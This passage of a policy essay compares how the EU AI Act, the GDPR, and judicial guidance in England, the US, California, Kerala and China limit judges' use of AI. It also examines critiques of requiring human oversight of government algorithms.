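Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026), a maker cannot avoid the high-risk rules just by adding a human reviewer, because the classification depends on what the system is for. The draft also counts a tool as high-risk if it helps a judge either to interpret the facts and the law or to apply the law, although the EU AI Act joins these two tasks with "and".

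Some systems that assist judges are exempt because they do only a narrow or preparatory task, or improve work a person has already finished. For example, a judge might write her judgment and then have a model compare it with the file and list factual questions she has not addressed. That model is exempt if it does not suggest the answers, but it is high-risk if it writes the judgment for her. Courts therefore have a legal incentive to let the judge write first, which also protects her from being swayed by a machine's draft.

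Other distinctions are harder to defend. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* page includes the example of a tool that builds a chronology from the evidence. The Commission considers the tool outside the high-risk rules because it organises the material without evaluating it. But every chronology leaves things out. In the car accident experiment, several judges erred because they overlooked when one of the friends had moved to another state, and a chronology without that date would encourage the same mistake.

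The rules also exclude tools that the parties' lawyers use, even though judges read, and sometimes sign, what those lawyers write.

Another gap in the Act is that it probably would not cover a program like Robodebt's, which only averaged people's income. The Act defines AI partly by its capacity to infer, and one of its recitals excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. Expert systems that reason from coded knowledge can still count as AI, so the 1986 nationality program might be covered.

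### When a score counts as a decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to personal data whether or not the program is AI. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly serious way. The right does not cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

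Organisations could try to avoid a rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee approve every result. Europe's data protection authorities said in their 2018 guidelines that a token gesture does not count as human involvement. Under the guidelines, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a more difficult arrangement, in which one company calculates a score and another makes the decision. A lender had refused a German woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how such scores work, but kept the weights secret and argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency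 would have no duty to explain the score, even though the lender could not explain it.

Eric Loomis faced much the same problem with his COMPAS score. The Wisconsin court was satisfied because the judge gave independent reasons for the sentence. Under the SCHUFA test, a court would also have to ask how much the score influenced the result. The comparison is only an analogy, because the GDPR does not cover criminal prosecutions, for which the EU has a separate directive.

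Even so, it would be hard to prove that a judge draws strongly on a score. In SCHUFA's case, the German court had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. Frequent agreement proves little by itself, since judges in the Dane County trial agreed with the risk tool almost as often when they had not seen its recommendation. A litigant would rarely be able to compare decisions made with and without the score.

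### Guidance for judges

Most guidance written for judges is less formal than these laws and closer to their daily work. In October 2025, the Judiciary of England and Wales replaced its guidance with *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), which treats AI as a possible secondary tool and tells judges to read the underlying documents themselves. The law firm Wiggin's *AI and the Judiciary* describes guidance that accepts AI for summarising long texts and administration but warns against using it for legal research or analysis. The UK Human Rights Blog's *The latest judicial guidance on AI* (2025) explains that judges must check a tool's output against primary sources.

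Colin Birss, the Judiciary of England and Wales' lead judge for AI, was one of the four judges who introduced the new guidance. In 2023 he pasted ChatGPT's summary of an area of law he already knew into a judgment. The guidance does not rule this out, since it allows judges to use AI as a reminder of things they would recognise as correct.

American guidance is more relaxed about legal research. Texas Bar Practice's *Potential Judicial Uses for AI or Generative AI* (2025) allows judges to use AI for this if the tool was trained on a comprehensive collection of reputable legal authorities. It also allows them to use generative AI to summarise briefs and depositions and to help draft routine administrative orders. The two countries' guidance may differ less than it seems to, because the English warning is mainly about public chatbots.

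FedScoop reported that the US federal courts received interim guidance in July 2025 that permits the use of AI. In a letter to Senator Grassley, the Administrative Office of the United States Courts said the guidance cautions against delegating core judicial functions, such as deciding cases, and recommends that users verify everything AI produces. The local courts of Washington, D.C. are stricter about delegation. Under their policy from the same month, users "may not delegate decision-making responsibilities to any AI tool", according to the D.C. Bar's *Guardrails First*.

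California's Rule 10.430 requires every court that allows generative AI to adopt a policy on matters such as confidentiality, accuracy and bias. The policy covers all work by court staff, but it covers judges only when they are not deciding cases. For deciding cases, a separate standard lists similar precautions that judges should take but are not required to. A clerk who drafts a memo therefore has firmer duties than the judge who bases a ruling on it. The Judicial Council presumably wanted to protect judicial independence.

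India has some of the strictest rules. In July 2025 the High Court of Kerala prohibited judges in the state's district courts from using AI to reach findings, orders or judgments. They may use approved tools for other tasks, but must check the results carefully.

The table compares four of these texts by task. The EU column follows the Commission's draft, and California's shows the standard for judges who are deciding cases:

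| Task | EU AI Act | England and Wales | California | Kerala |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Keyword search is not high-risk; choosing precedents to fit the facts is | Not recommended for anything the judge cannot verify | Allowed; judge should check accuracy | Approved tools; judge must check results |
| Summary | May be high-risk if it selects key arguments for the judge | Accepted, with care | Allowed; judge should check accuracy | Approved tools; judge must check results |
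| Drafting | High-risk, but polishing the judge's own text is exempt | No general ban | Allowed; judge should check accuracy | Not for reaching an order or judgment |
| Fact-finding | High-risk if the tool interprets evidence | Judge must read the documents | No specific limit | Prohibited |
| Applying the law | High-risk | AI analysis not recommended | No specific limit | Prohibited |
| Reasons | High-risk | AI analysis not recommended | No specific limit | AI may not reach the findings |
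| Signature | Final decision stays human, under a recital | Judge personally responsible | Ordinary judicial ethics apply | Judge fully responsible |
| Disclosure | Court must tell people when a high-risk system assists in a decision about them | No general duty | Judge should consider it | Court must record each use |

A rule that reserves the final decision for a judge may do little to limit the use of AI, as in China. In a December 2022 opinion, the Supreme People's Court said that AI must never decide cases in place of judges, however advanced it becomes. AI output may serve only as a reference, and judges may stop using AI at any time. But the same opinion encourages courts to use AI to examine evidence, find similar cases and generate legal documents. A Chinese judge could therefore have AI help with nearly every row of the table and still comply.

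UNESCO's voluntary 2025 guidelines for courts also treat AI as an aid to human judgment. That principle is easy to agree on because it settles few questions.

The differences over disclosure have more practical effect, because people can hardly contest a machine's contribution to their case if they do not know about it. From December 2027, a tenant in Paris should learn if their judge uses a high-risk drafting tool, while a tenant in Los Angeles might not.

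### Justice Lee's class actions

In *Rogers v McDonald’s Australia Ltd (AI-use)*, the Australian judge Justice Michael Lee (2026) has tried to separate work that needs human judgment from work that does not. He is managing a class action by restaurant managers who say they worked unpaid before and after their shifts. The records of who worked when are scattered across many businesses and formats. A lawyer told him that assembling such records in earlier cases had cost "vast" sums.

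In August 2026 Lee ordered the parties to discuss, with the help of technology experts, whether AI could do some of this work, and to report by 6 November. He did not choose a system or assign it any task, and he said the court should not entrust any substantive part of deciding the case to a machine. He wanted to use technology for work that does not require human judgment, so that lawyers and judges could concentrate on the rest.

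Two days later Lee (2026) made a similar order in *R&B Investments Pty Ltd (Trustee) v Blue Sky Alternative Investments Limited*, a dispute whose parties included investors and a failed fund manager. Four of the defendants had already spent a total of $8.2 million without filing any evidence. Lee suggested that AI might search all the documents, trace how a decision developed, and identify gaps or documents that contradict an emerging chronology. Nobody could read every document, so without AI, lawyers would realistically have to search by keyword and choose a small selection.

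He sensibly required that the parties be able to trace every statement to its source, find and challenge errors, and bring their own evidence. These conditions make checking easier for the parties, who are best placed to do it because each has a strong reason to look for mistakes that favour the other.

Still, organising and judging overlap. Both orders call for the parties to consider using AI for "managing and interpreting documents", and judgment usually begins with interpretation. The McDonald's case also depends partly on work that may be missing from the records. If a manager arrived at 5:30 to open a restaurant but clocked in at 6:00, a perfect summary of the records would show a 6:00 start, and someone would have to decide whether to believe the manager. Lee seems well aware that the records may be incomplete, since he wants to know exactly what they show before asking what they omit.

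### Oversight as an alibi

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks that requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that require it and found that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong. He also argued that promising oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial systems. If something goes wrong, the officials who chose the system and the company that sold it can blame the person who was supposed to catch the error.

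In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue that lawmakers often add a person to an automated process without deciding what that person should do. Lawmakers hope to combine the strengths of people and machines, but the combined system can fail in new ways, for example when the machine hands over a case with too little information. A person might be there to correct errors, give reasons, protect the dignity of those affected, take responsibility or slow the process down. These roles can conflict, so someone meant to slow down imprisonment should not also have a target for clearing the backlog.

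The worst role is to take the blame for harm one cannot prevent. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Nevada's plan for unemployment appeals came close to creating one, because a referee's name would have been on every mistake, but the agency had set a pace that left her no time to check.

Judges are less exposed than referees because nobody can order an independent judge to sign a draft, but they do not choose their caseloads either. A judge can reasonably be held responsible for citing a case that does not exist, since her chambers can check the citation in minutes. Blaming her for missing an omission in a summary of 5,000 pages is less reasonable if the court gave her the summary because she had no time to read them. England's instruction to read the underlying documents avoids this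 problem, but following it takes up much of the time that the summary was meant to save.

One reply to the critics is that a duty can be useful even when people often fail to fulfil it, because the losing party can enforce it. The Quebec court annulled the award because the arbitrator had a duty to decide the case himself. If the law had let him delegate the decision, the care provider could have complained only about other faults in the process. Amato won because a human decision-maker needed evidence of the debt, and an average did not qualify as evidence.

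Defenders of human judges can also reply that Green's evidence is mainly about catching errors. Someone who wants a fellow citizen to pass sentence, so that judge and prisoner are subject to the same law, has a reason that does not depend on error rates. This reply only helps if the judge actually decides the sentence rather than signing a draft without reading it.

Green proposes shifting the burden from the individual reviewer to the institution. As *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* summarises the proposal, an agency would have to justify its use of an algorithm, evaluate it, obtain democratic review and approval, and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. Institutional review is better suited to catching a fault like Robodebt's, which was the same in every case. But institutions fail too, and Robodebt went ahead despite a warning from the government's own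 lawyers.

The two approaches can work together. Crootof, Kaminski and Price object to adding a person and doing nothing more, but they do not propose removing people from decisions. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economic institute, makes the same objection in the IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, saying that too many people see human oversight as a panacea.

### Time, training, information and power

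Whether a duty to involve a person protects anyone therefore depends on what else the rules require. The EU AI Act has the fullest conditions. Overseers must have training, authority, and enough information to understand the system's limits and interpret its output. The GDPR guidelines also require competence and the power to change the result, and they are clearer that the reviewer should look at the relevant data as well as the machine's answer. Kerala requires judges and staff to attend training on AI. California's rule does not require training, but staff must take reasonable steps to verify what they use.

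Judges already have the legal power to reject a machine's output, but they may face pressure not to use it. The Chinese opinion that lets judges stop using AI also supports software that warns when a ruling deviates from those in similar cases. Such a warning could catch a careless mistake. If the warning also goes to the judge's superiors, she may find it safer to follow the pattern, even when there is good reason to depart from it.

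None of these texts sets a minimum time for review. The AI Act requires "necessary support", which might include time, but a court could easily read it as technical help. The Los Angeles staff who reviewed default judgments had about four minutes per case, which would have been too little however well they were trained. A fixed minimum would be crude, since an undisputed debt needs less time than a custody dispute. A court could instead time a sample of careful reviews and assign enough staff to allow that much time.

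Kerala's policy requires courts to record every use of AI, including the tool and how a person verified the output. This is the most useful requirement for finding out whether review works. If the courts also recorded what each check found and what the judge changed, and had someone independently recheck a sample, they could estimate how many errors reviewers catch and miss.
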